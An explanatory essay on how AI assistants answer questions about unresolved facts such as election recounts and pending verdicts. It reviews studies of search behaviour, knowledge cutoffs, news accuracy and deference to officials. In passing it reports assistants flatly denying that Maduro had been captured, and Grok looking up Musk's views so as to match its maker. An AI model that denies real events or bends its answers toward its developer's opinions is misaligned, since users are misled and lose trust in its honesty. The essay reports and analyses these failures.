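# How AI assistants should answer questions about facts that are still officially unresolved

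## What makes a fact officially unresolved?

A fact is *officially unresolved* when nobody with the authority to settle it has done so. Examples include who won an election while officials are still counting the votes, whether a defendant committed the alleged crime, and how many people died in an attack an hour ago. A fact is also officially unresolved if the competent body, such as an election board or a court, has settled it but the decision faces a formal or serious challenge. The *resolution* is the later event that closes the question, such as a certification, a verdict or a final report.

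Unresolved facts differ from recent ones. A football result is final within minutes of the whistle, while a forty-year-old murder may still be unsolved. Researchers mostly test assistants on questions that already have an agreed answer, so a good score on last week's news is, by itself, little evidence of how an assistant handles open questions.

### One question, several correct answers

On 23 November 2026, officials certified that the Republican, Ed Schimmel, had beaten the Democrat, David Fournier, by 40 votes in that month's election for Ohio's 44th House District, a seat in the state legislature (Carbonaro, *Ohio election flips to Democrat after officials find uncounted ballots*, 2026). The margin was small enough to trigger an automatic recount. On 1 December, Lucas County announced that its totals had left out 2,567 early ballots. According to ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results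 from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026), staff had rebuilt the election database, saved two days of results to external storage and never re-imported them. With those ballots included, Fournier led by 312 votes.

The county recounted anyway. Its board unanimously certified Fournier as the winner on 4 December, and the state certified its results as a whole the next day, as Mock (2026) reported in *Recount confirms win for Ohio Democrat who flipped state House seat*. The right answer to "Who won?" changed several times between 3 November and 5 December, even though the paper ballots sat unchanged in secure storage.

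| Date of the question | Official status | An accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | Unofficial returns only | There is no official winner yet. |
| 24 November | Schimmel certified by 40 votes, automatic recount to come | Schimmel won the certified count by 40 votes, and a recount could change that. |
| 2 December | Lucas County's amended totals put Fournier 312 ahead, recount to come | Fournier appears to have won, pending a recount. |
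| 5 December | Fournier certified after the recount | Fournier won. |

The answer for 24 November was true that day and is still true, because it reports what officials had declared. A flat "Schimmel won" was false from the start, though nobody could have shown it at the time. Kasler (2026), in *Democrats may have picked up another Ohio House seat*, was similarly careful on the evening of the announcement, writing that Democrats "appear to have won" the seat.

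News organisations add a further stage by "calling" races, which means announcing a winner once they judge that the trailing candidate cannot catch up. The Associated Press (AP) had still not called the Ohio race on 2 December. In Minnesota's 1st Congressional District, the state board certified a 322-vote lead for the Democrat, Jake Johnson, on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Rep. Brad Finstad requests hand recount in Minnesota's 1st District* (2026). A hand recount of more than 325,000 ballots then cut the lead to 317. The AP called the race that evening, 3 December, although 152 challenged ballots were still before the state board and certification was not due until 8 December, according to MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026).

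The stages have no fixed order, and their names can be misleading. The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Results, Canvass and Certification*, a US federal guide, explains that only election officials provide official results, whatever the media have called, and that jurisdictions may carry out the checks in different orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Results*, final results are called "certified". But the Ohio results called certified on 23 November lasted only eight days. The county had certified them, but the state had not. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3505.38* (2025), officials issue certificates of election only after the deadline for requesting recounts has passed and any recounts are complete. An assistant that describes results as "certified" therefore needs to say who certified them and which steps remain.

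### Official status and underlying fact

"Who won?" can be a question about the *official status* of the race, meaning whom officials have declared elected so far, or about the *underlying fact* of who received more valid votes. The two usually agree, so nobody needs to separate them, but in Ohio they differed for eight days.

The philosopher John Searle's distinction between institutional facts and brute facts, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), helps explain why a declaration settles some questions but not others. It is an institutional fact that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, because this depends on the human institution of money. It is a brute fact that Mount Everest has snow near its summit, which would be true even if no institutions existed. Institutional facts are still objective. Citizenship exists only because people collectively accept it, but whether Searle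 is a citizen of the United States doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

Institutions often create such facts through speech. In the essay "A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts", Searle calls these utterances declarations. If someone with the right position appoints you chairman, you are chairman. Searle puts verdicts and umpires' calls in a mixed class called representative declarations. An umpire who calls a runner out makes a claim about what happened on the field. The claim may be wrong, but if the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for baseball purposes "regardless of the facts in the case". Searle explains that arguments about the facts have to end somewhere so that the next step can begin, such as freeing or jailing a prisoner. One test for telling the two classes apart is that a judge or an umpire can lie in giving a ruling, while a person cannot lie in declaring war.

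An election certification fits this mixed class well. Lucas County's board claimed that the votes added up a certain way, and the same act moved Schimmel a step closer to office. The claim was false, but it had official force until the board replaced it.

Why did the board replace it at all, if the declaration is what counts? In *A Realer Institutional Reality*, Flynn amends Searle by arguing that institutional facts often rest on shared beliefs about what is true as well as on collective acceptance, and that these beliefs justify the status. People accept a certified winner largely because they believe that the winner got more votes. Once people stop believing this, the declaration loses its justification, even before anyone withdraws it.

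Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Herbert Packer (1964), in *Two Models of the Criminal Process*, contrasted factual guilt with legal guilt. A person is factually guilty if they did the act, and legally guilty only when a competent court has found them so by the proper procedure. After conviction, a presumption of guilt replaces the presumption of innocence in appeals, parole and clemency, according to LLRX's *The Age of Innocence* (2011). But a verdict doesn't change who did the act, so a court can convict someone who is factually innocent.

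Unlike an appointment, an official death toll is a report, and it is only as accurate as the count behind it. When a ministry announces 40 dead, the announcement doesn't make the number true, even for official purposes, the way an umpire's call makes a runner out. An assistant that treats all official statements alike will either treat a ministry's estimate as a verdict or treat a verdict as one opinion among several.

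### Ways of being unresolved

A matter is pending when the body with authority to decide it has started work, or soon will, but has not reached a decision. Minnesota's 152 challenged ballots were pending on 3 December. A provisional figure is one that a responsible body publishes but expects to revise, such as an election-night return or an early casualty count. The two conditions often occur together, but a pending verdict has no interim result for an assistant to quote, while a provisional figure is useful to the user as long as the answer includes its date and source.

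A decision can also open a period of dispute. Stone (2026) describes an example in *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts*. A Justice Department lawsuit and criminal investigations had for a time put the certification of the state's US Senate race in doubt. Once certified, Alaska's result was official but still open to contest, as criminal convictions are while under appeal.

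The problem is harder when rival authorities dispute who may decide. After the US presidential election of 1876, competing officials in Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina each sent Congress their own electoral votes. There were two official answers to what the return showed until Congress created a commission to choose between them. An assistant that reports a single official status in such a case takes a side, and its wording may not show that it has.

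Some legal questions will never have an official answer. Lee Harvey Oswald died two days after the assassination of President Kennedy, so he was never tried, and his legal guilt will never be determined. Whether he shot Kennedy is a separate question. The Warren Commission examined the evidence and concluded in 1964 that Oswald fired the shots. The lack of a trial means that no court convicted Oswald, but it doesn't mean that we cannot know who killed Kennedy.

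### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An assistant is built on a language model, a large mathematical function that produces text piece by piece. Developers train the model on a very large collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how each passage continues. They then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shapes its tone, its caution and how readily it declines to answer. The training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the *knowledge cutoff*. A model whose data stop in August 2026 has no information about the November vote, and one whose data stop on 25 November might have information only about Schimmel's victory.

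*Retrieval* partly makes up for this. The assistant searches for documents, usually on the web, and the system adds the results to the model's input along with the user's question. The answer then depends on which documents the search returns. A search on the Ohio race could return a story from 24 November and another from 5 December, each accurate when published, and the model would have to use the dates to choose between them.

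The last component is the developer's instructions, which come before the conversation and are hidden from the user. They may give today's date, require a search before any answer about an election, or direct voters to an official website. The date matters because without it a model cannot reliably estimate how much time has passed since its cutoff.

### Three sources of doubt

An assistant's answer can be uncertain because the evidence is incomplete, the sources conflict, or the model's information is old. If the assistant says only "it's unclear," the user can't tell which of these reasons applies or what to do next.

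If the evidence is incomplete, nobody knows the answer yet. More searching will not help, so the user has to wait. The assistant should give the latest figure and say when it dates from and what is still missing: "With two counties still to report, the official count at 10 p.m. has Smith ahead by 900 votes."

Where sources conflict, the assistant should attribute each claim to its source and give the reason for the difference if there is one. On 2 December, a good answer about Ohio would have been: "The county certified Schimmel as the winner by 40 votes on 23 November, but it now says it left out 2,567 ballots, and its corrected totals put Fournier ahead by 312." Presenting the two totals as equally credible would have been misleading, because the later one corrected the earlier one.

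An assistant whose information is out of date should say so, as in "My information ends in August 2026 and this election was in November, so there is probably a result that I don't have." The usual mistake is to say "The result is not yet known", which is a claim about the world and would have been false on 5 December. If the assistant can search, it is better to do that.

### Calibration

Once the source of the doubt is clear, an assistant should also state how large the doubt is. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. Suppose an assistant answers 20 questions about close races and calls each answer "80 per cent likely". If 16 prove right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 12 do, it was right 60 per cent of the time and was overconfident by 20 percentage points. A single race cannot show whether the assistant is well calibrated,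 because an 80 per cent forecast should fail one time in five.

Calibration alone does not make answers useful. An assistant that picked a candidate by coin toss in every two-way race, and always stated 50 per cent confidence, would be almost perfectly calibrated but would give users no information about who was likely to win. Scoring rules, which grade stated probabilities against outcomes, can penalise uninformative answers as well as overconfident ones.

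Forecasts about unresolved facts are harder to score because someone has to choose which event counts as the outcome. A forecast in mid-November that Schimmel would win would have counted as correct on 23 November and as wrong on 5 December. The forecaster also has to specify the exact claim, because "Fournier received more votes" and "Fournier will take the seat" can deserve different probabilities on the same day.

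### Two opposite errors

An assistant can state an open matter as settled. Saying "Schimmel won" on 24 November without mentioning the recount was one such error, and calling a defendant a murderer before trial is another. An assistant can also treat a settled matter as open, for instance by describing District 44 as too close to call a year later, or by declining to name the winner of an election that nobody is challenging. This second error makes baseless doubts seem credible, even though it looks cautious. Stale information can cause either error, depending on when the training data end.

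If a developer instructs an assistant to hedge every answer about elections, it will make fewer premature claims but will cast doubt on finished counts more often. How much the assistant hedges has to depend on the particular case, which requires judging when a challenge is serious enough to keep a question open. Legal thought offers no single threshold. What Packer calls the Due Process Model puts very little weight on finality, and allows review for as long as an allegation of factual error has not had a proper hearing. The rival Crime Control Model puts a high value on finality and would close the matter much sooner.

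The Due Process standard is too strict for a reference answer if it counts any theoretical chance of revision as doubt. Ohio's secretary of state kept the legal power to amend the certified totals after 5 December, and Mock reported that Schimmel was requesting records but thought it "premature" to commit to legal action. If such a power or a dissatisfied losing candidate were enough to leave a result unresolved, no election would ever be resolved. An answer given that day should have said "Fournier won" in its first sentence and mentioned the continuing audit in its second.

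The Minnesota race on the evening of 3 December calls for the same kind of judgement. It was formally open, with 152 ballots in dispute. But even if the board had moved every one of them from Johnson to the Republican, Brad Finstad, reducing the lead by two votes each time, the lead would have shrunk by 304 and Johnson would still have won by 13. Answering that the race was "still undecided" would have matched the official status but misled the person asking.

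## Why do assistants get recent events wrong?

An assistant can judge a case like Minnesota's only if it has that evening's numbers, and often it does not. An assistant with web access has to decide whether to search, write a query, receive a ranked list of pages, read them, reconcile them with what the model learned in training, and write the answer. A mistake at any of these steps can make the answer wrong, and the user usually sees only the answer.

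### The Maduro case

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the technology magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which is built around web search, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, notes that Claude and Google's assistant avoided the mistake, and that reputable outlets had reported the capture before Wired asked.

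Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" and blamed the knowledge cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article by Columbia University's Tow Center, rejected this explanation. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searches cost money and slow replies, so companies use automatic routing to pick the questions that need one, and they don't disclose how the routing works. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and had therefore used less computing power on it.

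The Tow Center has the stronger argument, although its retest can't show why ChatGPT searched on one day and not on the other. By 5 January, far more coverage was available, and OpenAI may have intervened. When Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after reading about Wired's test, the problem appeared to have been patched. A patch that quick would almost certainly have changed the routing or the instructions, not the training data, which also suggests that the cutoff was not the real obstacle.

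Neither explanation accounts for the flat denial. A model whose data end in September 2024 has no evidence either way about January 2026, so without a search the accurate reply was that it couldn't tell. Both assistants instead treated the lack of reports in old data as a sign that nothing had happened. CJR called Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it included the words "as of late 2025". That was generous, because those words applied to Maduro's presidency, while the same reply stated without a date that there had been no such invasion.

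### Deciding whether to search

According to *Look It Up* (2025), a test of built-in web search, developers' documentation suggests that the models themselves judge whether a search would improve the answer. This is awkward for news, because the model's training data doesn't include the event that makes a search necessary. The model has to rely on indirect signs, such as the wording of the question.

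In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested whether assistants search when they need to. They built 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the tested models' training data had ended, and 200 on general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 per cent of the news questions and only 1 per cent of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "Not enough information to answer", even though it had a search tool.

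More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1, adding points when it searched and answered correctly and subtracting points for most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored higher on questions with a cue (0.83 to 0.85) than on questions without one (0.57 to 0.58). People asking about a live event often leave out the date because it seems obvious, as in "Who won District 44?"

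The comparison between products is rough. Most of the models received an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a flaw in the test code left that instruction out for GPT-5 mini.

Models also differ widely in how often they search the web when given identical requests. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Developers' instructions explain part of the variation. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini raised its number only from 140 to 169, so the choice of model made more difference than the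 instructions did.

Web search did not reliably make answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search and compared its answers with and without web access, scoring factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. With search, GPT-5.3-chat's score rose from 2.81 to 3.50, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. These were everyday prompts on all sorts of topics, so the result doesn't mean that Claude should search less for news.

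Developers want an assistant to search nearly every time it is asked about elections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports a test of more than 200 prompts about the US midterms, each in three wordings. The prompts covered candidates, voting procedures, polling, dates and key races. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95 per cent. Anthropic concluded that people who ask about the midterms consistently reach up-to-date information.

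The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Opus 4.7 still answered about one question in twelve without searching, and Anthropic didn't specify which ones in its announcement. All three sample prompts that Anthropic published contain "2026", the kind of cue that made searches more likely in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test. The trigger rate also measures only whether the model searched, so a search counts as a success even if the query was vague, the top page was out of date, or the answer described a county's certification as final. Finding those failures requires grading the answers themselves, as audits of voting information do.

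### Writing the query

Once a model decides to search, it turns the user's message into search queries. Amani and colleagues also studied conversations that users of four platforms had donated. Nearly 80 per cent of the prompts ran to more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Assistants often sent several queries for one prompt, with a median of two for Claude and four for Grok.

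When an assistant shortens a question into a search query, it can drop the part that matters. "Has the state certified the District 44 result, or only the county?" might become "Ohio District 44 results", which will bring back vote totals with little about their status. A query can also repeat the user's mistake. If someone asks why a jury convicted a defendant whose trial is still going on, an assistant that takes the question literally will search for reports of a conviction.

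### Finding the right page

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the later steps. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers generated 25 five-option questions from that day's stories on each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They put the 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4, GPT-5 85.0, and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead over Grok 4 means little because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions.

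Much of the models' accuracy depended on search. Without it, accuracy on the English-language questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51 and 61 per cent. Grok 4 went from about one mistake in 25 questions a day to twelve. Even the lower scores overstate the models' knowledge, because blind guessing would have earned 20 per cent and some background knowledge helps to rule out options.

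Three AI judges then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. All three agreed on only a little over half, so each cause's share is approximate.

| Cause, as Suzgun and colleagues label it | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found little or nothing relevant |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The search found a page on the same topic with different details |
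| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but gave a reply that the test could not score |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model put its own reasoning or prior beliefs above the page |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The answer attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model misread the right page |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The answer mixed up dates or gave outdated information |
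| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The answer dropped or misapplied a word such as "proposed", which separates a bill from an enacted law |

More than 70 per cent of the errors arose because the model did not have the right page. One question asked what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 per cent, but English-language sources give 10 to 12 per cent, and a model that retrieved one of those answered from it. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 per cent correct against 89 to 91 per cent for the other services. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have made the problem worse.

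Law and business also affect which sources an assistant uses. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against AI firms, so an assistant whose developer respects those restrictions has to find the same fact elsewhere.

For an unresolved fact, the page that matters may be a county notice or court docket that few, if any, other sites repeat. The failures in the BBC test clustered around similar material, such as village-level incidents, local administrative details and remarks by people the English-language media rarely cover.

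### Reading the page

When a chatbot found a correct source, it nearly always extracted the right answer. Only 23 of the 1,497 errors involved a dropped or misapplied qualifier, but this is weak evidence that assistants handle qualifiers well, because the questions asked for figures, names, places and quotations and so seldom depended on a qualifier. Suzgun and colleagues also found that some answer options had lost qualifiers, such as the BBC's "more than 34%" becoming "34%", and they scored these items as written.

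When a fact is unresolved, the qualifier is often the most important part of the answer, as "by the county" was in Ohio. A test of such questions would have to count an answer as wrong if it left out the qualifier.

Confusion about dates was probably more common than the table suggests. The researchers note that it also occurred in errors the judges classified as source divergence, such as when a model mistook an article's publication date for the date of the event. During a recount, that mistake could make an outdated total look current.

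Every question in this test had an agreed answer that the BBC had published that day, so the scores cover recent facts, not unresolved ones. All four developers have released newer models since February 2026, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

### Reconciling the page with memory

In about 8 per cent of the errors, the model had relevant evidence and overrode it. Gemini 3 Pro did this most often, in 21 per cent of its errors. Overriding a page is sensible when the page is wrong, but not when the model is out of date. These cases would be easier to tell apart if models could report where their own knowledge ends, but many cannot.

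*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, with no search, and looked for the dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly dropped. It compared those dates with the cutoff the developer had declared and the one the model gave when asked. The table shows five of the models tested.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops | Declined to answer after the last drop |
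|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

A model has no record of its own training, so it generates a cutoff date the way it generates any other text, from patterns in its data and from whatever its developer trained it to say. Those patterns tend to make the date too early. People keep writing about an event for years, so the data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff, and most documents that mention cutoffs describe older models. When gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, it may have been repeating the date OpenAI had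 declared for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

An assistant may not have a single training cutoff date to report. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on events up to early 2023 and very badly on events after December 2024. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about events in between. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that different stages of training used data ending at different times.

The last column of the table matters most to users. The researchers told every model to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, still tried to answer 87 per cent of the questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. When a model does this and also fails to search, it can produce answers like the ones about Maduro.

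Developers can supply some of what the model lacks by stating its knowledge cutoff and today's date in their instructions. Suzgun and colleagues compared two sets of published instructions. Claude's named a cutoff, though one seven months later than the cutoff in the model's documentation, and told the model to say so when it could not know whether a later event had happened. Grok's described its knowledge as "continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff", which seems risky if a search fails to run. Suzgun and colleagues caution that they cannot tell how much such wording affects accuracy. Their own questions included the current date, which users rarely provide.

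The date can also change answers to questions that don't depend on it. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six small open models the same standard test questions, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and changed only the date in the instructions. Switching between two dates in 2024–2026 turned a median of 6.6 per cent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3 per cent of answers. Overall scores barely moved, because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

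None of those questions depended on the date, so the experiment doesn't show that dates cause errors about news. It does make retests harder to interpret. New information is the obvious explanation when an assistant changes its answer after two days, as ChatGPT did about Maduro, but a few answers might have changed without it.

### Writing the answer

On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues ran one day's questions both with five answer options and without any, as real users ask them, giving 850 paired answers. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent with options and about 71 per cent without them. It fell by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22 for GPT-4o-mini.

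Some of that loss may come from chatbots rightly declining to answer. The graders counted replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, along with false answers. This is reasonable when the BBC has published the answer. But if nobody can yet establish the fact, declining to answer may be best, and a test with this rule would reward developers for training chatbots not to do so.

Links to sources don't show which answers to trust. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8 per cent of its answers and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7 per cent and came third. Amani and colleagues also found claims based on search results the assistant had read but not cited, so a user who checks every link may still not find the source of a claim.

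### False premises

A question can contain an untrue assumption, called a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues tested assistants on false premises by changing one detail in questions drawn from four days of US and Canadian news. For example, the BBC had described the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked about the six survivors, and one of the options was the BBC's description of the victims. They also added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

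The four chatbots in this test scored between 88 and 96 per cent on normal questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70 per cent and GPT-5 scored 19, barely better than guessing. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives 55 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 46 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The test also measured how often each model pointed out the false detail in its reasoning. The rates were 80 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 78 for Claude, 59 for Grok and 36 for GPT-5.

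Grok scored highest even though it detected fewer false details than Gemini or Claude. Suzgun and colleagues credit its search, which they say often recovered the true facts anyway. But they also describe the score as a rate of abstention, and a chatbot that picks "Insufficient information" has not recovered any facts. Grok may simply have been more prone to abstain. Each model was also tested on only 100 questions, all in English.

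Questions about unresolved facts often assume an official status. For example, "What sentence did he get?" assumes a conviction. "By how many votes did Schimmel win?" was a fair question on 24 November, but its premise needed correcting by 2 December. The researchers planted plain errors, and a premise that is only premature or out of date is probably harder to catch because pages that support it are easy to find.

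Perplexity made the opposite mistake in January by rejecting a true premise. An assistant trained to challenge unfamiliar premises would catch more false ones, but it would also deny more real events unless it searched first.

### What fresh pages cannot fix

On 24 November, even an assistant that searched promptly, found the latest report on Ohio's District 44 and read it correctly could not have learned about the missing ballots, because the county had not yet announced them.

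Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested how assistants answer before and after a correction is published. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, then again once it was online. Over five months they listed 33 errors from before publication and six from after, on subjects ranging from a council's paperwork to images of the war with Iran.

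The models often corrected their errors after a fact-check was published. Most had accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, and all of those corrected themselves afterwards. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their error about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, but two other Gemini models continued to call the picture real. Grok also withdrew a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

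Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so its counts can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date. Google added that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the corrections were presumably already online, so the retest is weak evidence of what users saw on the first day.

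The facts in these cases were never unresolved, because the pictures were fake from the start. But before publication, no page with the right answer existed, so anyone who asked then was in much the same position as someone asking about a count in progress.

The old page usually stays online after a correction appears, and may rank above it. Full Fact's results don't show whether this caused the persistent errors or whether the models failed to search. The newest page can also be wrong. An article from 6 December could repeat Schimmel's 40-vote margin from an old story, even though the county's 1 December announcement explained why that margin was wrong. An assistant has to use the text of the pages, not their dates, to work out which count replaced which.

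## When should an assistant defer to officials?

The body that made a mistake often publishes the correction. Lucas County issued a faulty certificate in November 2026 and announced the missing ballots a week later. An assistant that read both notices had to decide how far to trust the county each time. *Deference* means adopting a source's position because of who the source is, without weighing its evidence oneself. Everyone needs to defer to some sources every day, but an assistant decides whether to defer on behalf of millions of people at once.

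### What the published rules require

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a public statement of how they should behave. The constitution says Claude's uncertainty should follow the evidence, even where that puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. It also condemns "epistemic cowardice", which it defines as giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" to avoid controversy or placate someone. Because this definition depends on motive, an assistant can still honestly say "Nobody knows yet, because two counties haven't reported", though "there are many views on who won" usually isn't an honest answer.

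In the same chapter, however, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that doing so could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude may disagree with experts when it has "good reason to", but it must mostly judge for itself what counts as a good reason.

The constitution allows Claude to answer within a framework whose assumptions are clear from context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot. By the same logic, "Schimmel is the certified winner" was an honest answer on 24 November to someone who asked whom the county had certified. But the constitution also rules out technically true statements that leave a false impression, so the answer would have needed to mention the recount if the user seemed to want to know who would take the seat.

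OpenAI published the current version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Under the Model Spec, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

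The version that OpenAI (2025) issued a year earlier included a more specific test. On topics with several perspectives, the assistant was to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". But every ministry in a country may accept a claim with very little evidence behind it, and the wording doesn't specify which measure then takes priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Unresolved facts raise many difficult cases, but Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about such cases.

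The companies also differ over who can override these standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The company promises never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through its own hidden instructions, but this promise covers OpenAI's own products. A ministry that built a chatbot on an OpenAI model would be a developer, and could presumably instruct it to present the ministry's account. Anthropic lets business customers instruct Claude to decline certain questions, but not to give users false information that could deceive them. These policies describe what the companies intend, and both admit that their models don't always behave as described.

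xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been the most openly suspicious of authority. Fortune (2025) reported that it had warned its assistant, Grok, in May 2025 not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In July it added that Grok should "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and shouldn't avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Antisemitic posts in which Grok invoked Hitler followed, according to PolitiFact. The sequence doesn't prove that the new wording caused the posts, and xAI blamed old code that had led Grok to echo extremist users of X.

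Advice not to defer automatically seems reasonable, but an assistant that discounts officials and the press still has to get its information somewhere. The programmer Simon Willison quoted xAI's account of another fault that month. According to xAI, when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". By February 2026, Grok 4 was citing the BBC in more than a quarter of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues' news questions, so it still relied on established media.

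In the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, President Trump told US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A truth-seeking model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo on applying the order, M-26-04, which requires agencies to write the principles into contracts, collect documentation from vendors and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

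Neither text makes the government's own position the standard for what is true. But the government is the customer and judges whether a vendor has complied, so vendors have some reason not to contradict it.

### The case for deference

Philosophers disagree about when to trust what other people say. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), thought that testimony deserves belief only as far as experience shows that such witnesses tend to be right. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), thought that people may believe what others tell them until something counts against it. Both views support trusting a county's routine vote count, because counties have long and mostly good records. The views differ over a body with no record, such as a new ministry announcing its first casualty figures, because only Hume would want a further reason to believe the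 figures before accepting them.

Officials usually have one of two advantages over an outsider. Ned Hall, in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), distinguishes database experts, who have more information, from analyst experts, who are better at judging the information available. Lucas County's staff were database experts on the vote because they had access to storage drives and paper ballots that no outsider could inspect. Virologists reading published genomes are analyst experts. An assistant needs information that a database expert lacks or has ignored to reasonably depart from that expert's view. It needs a better argument to depart from an analyst expert's view, and a persuasive one isn't enough, because a language model can produce a persuasive argument for almost anything.

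An assistant should hesitate before trusting its own answer over an official one. Suppose an official body gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and an assistant working from public documents gets 80. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 23 questions, with the officials right on 19 and the assistant on four. An assistant that always sided with itself would be wrong in more than four out of five disagreements, despite answering 80% of all the questions correctly.

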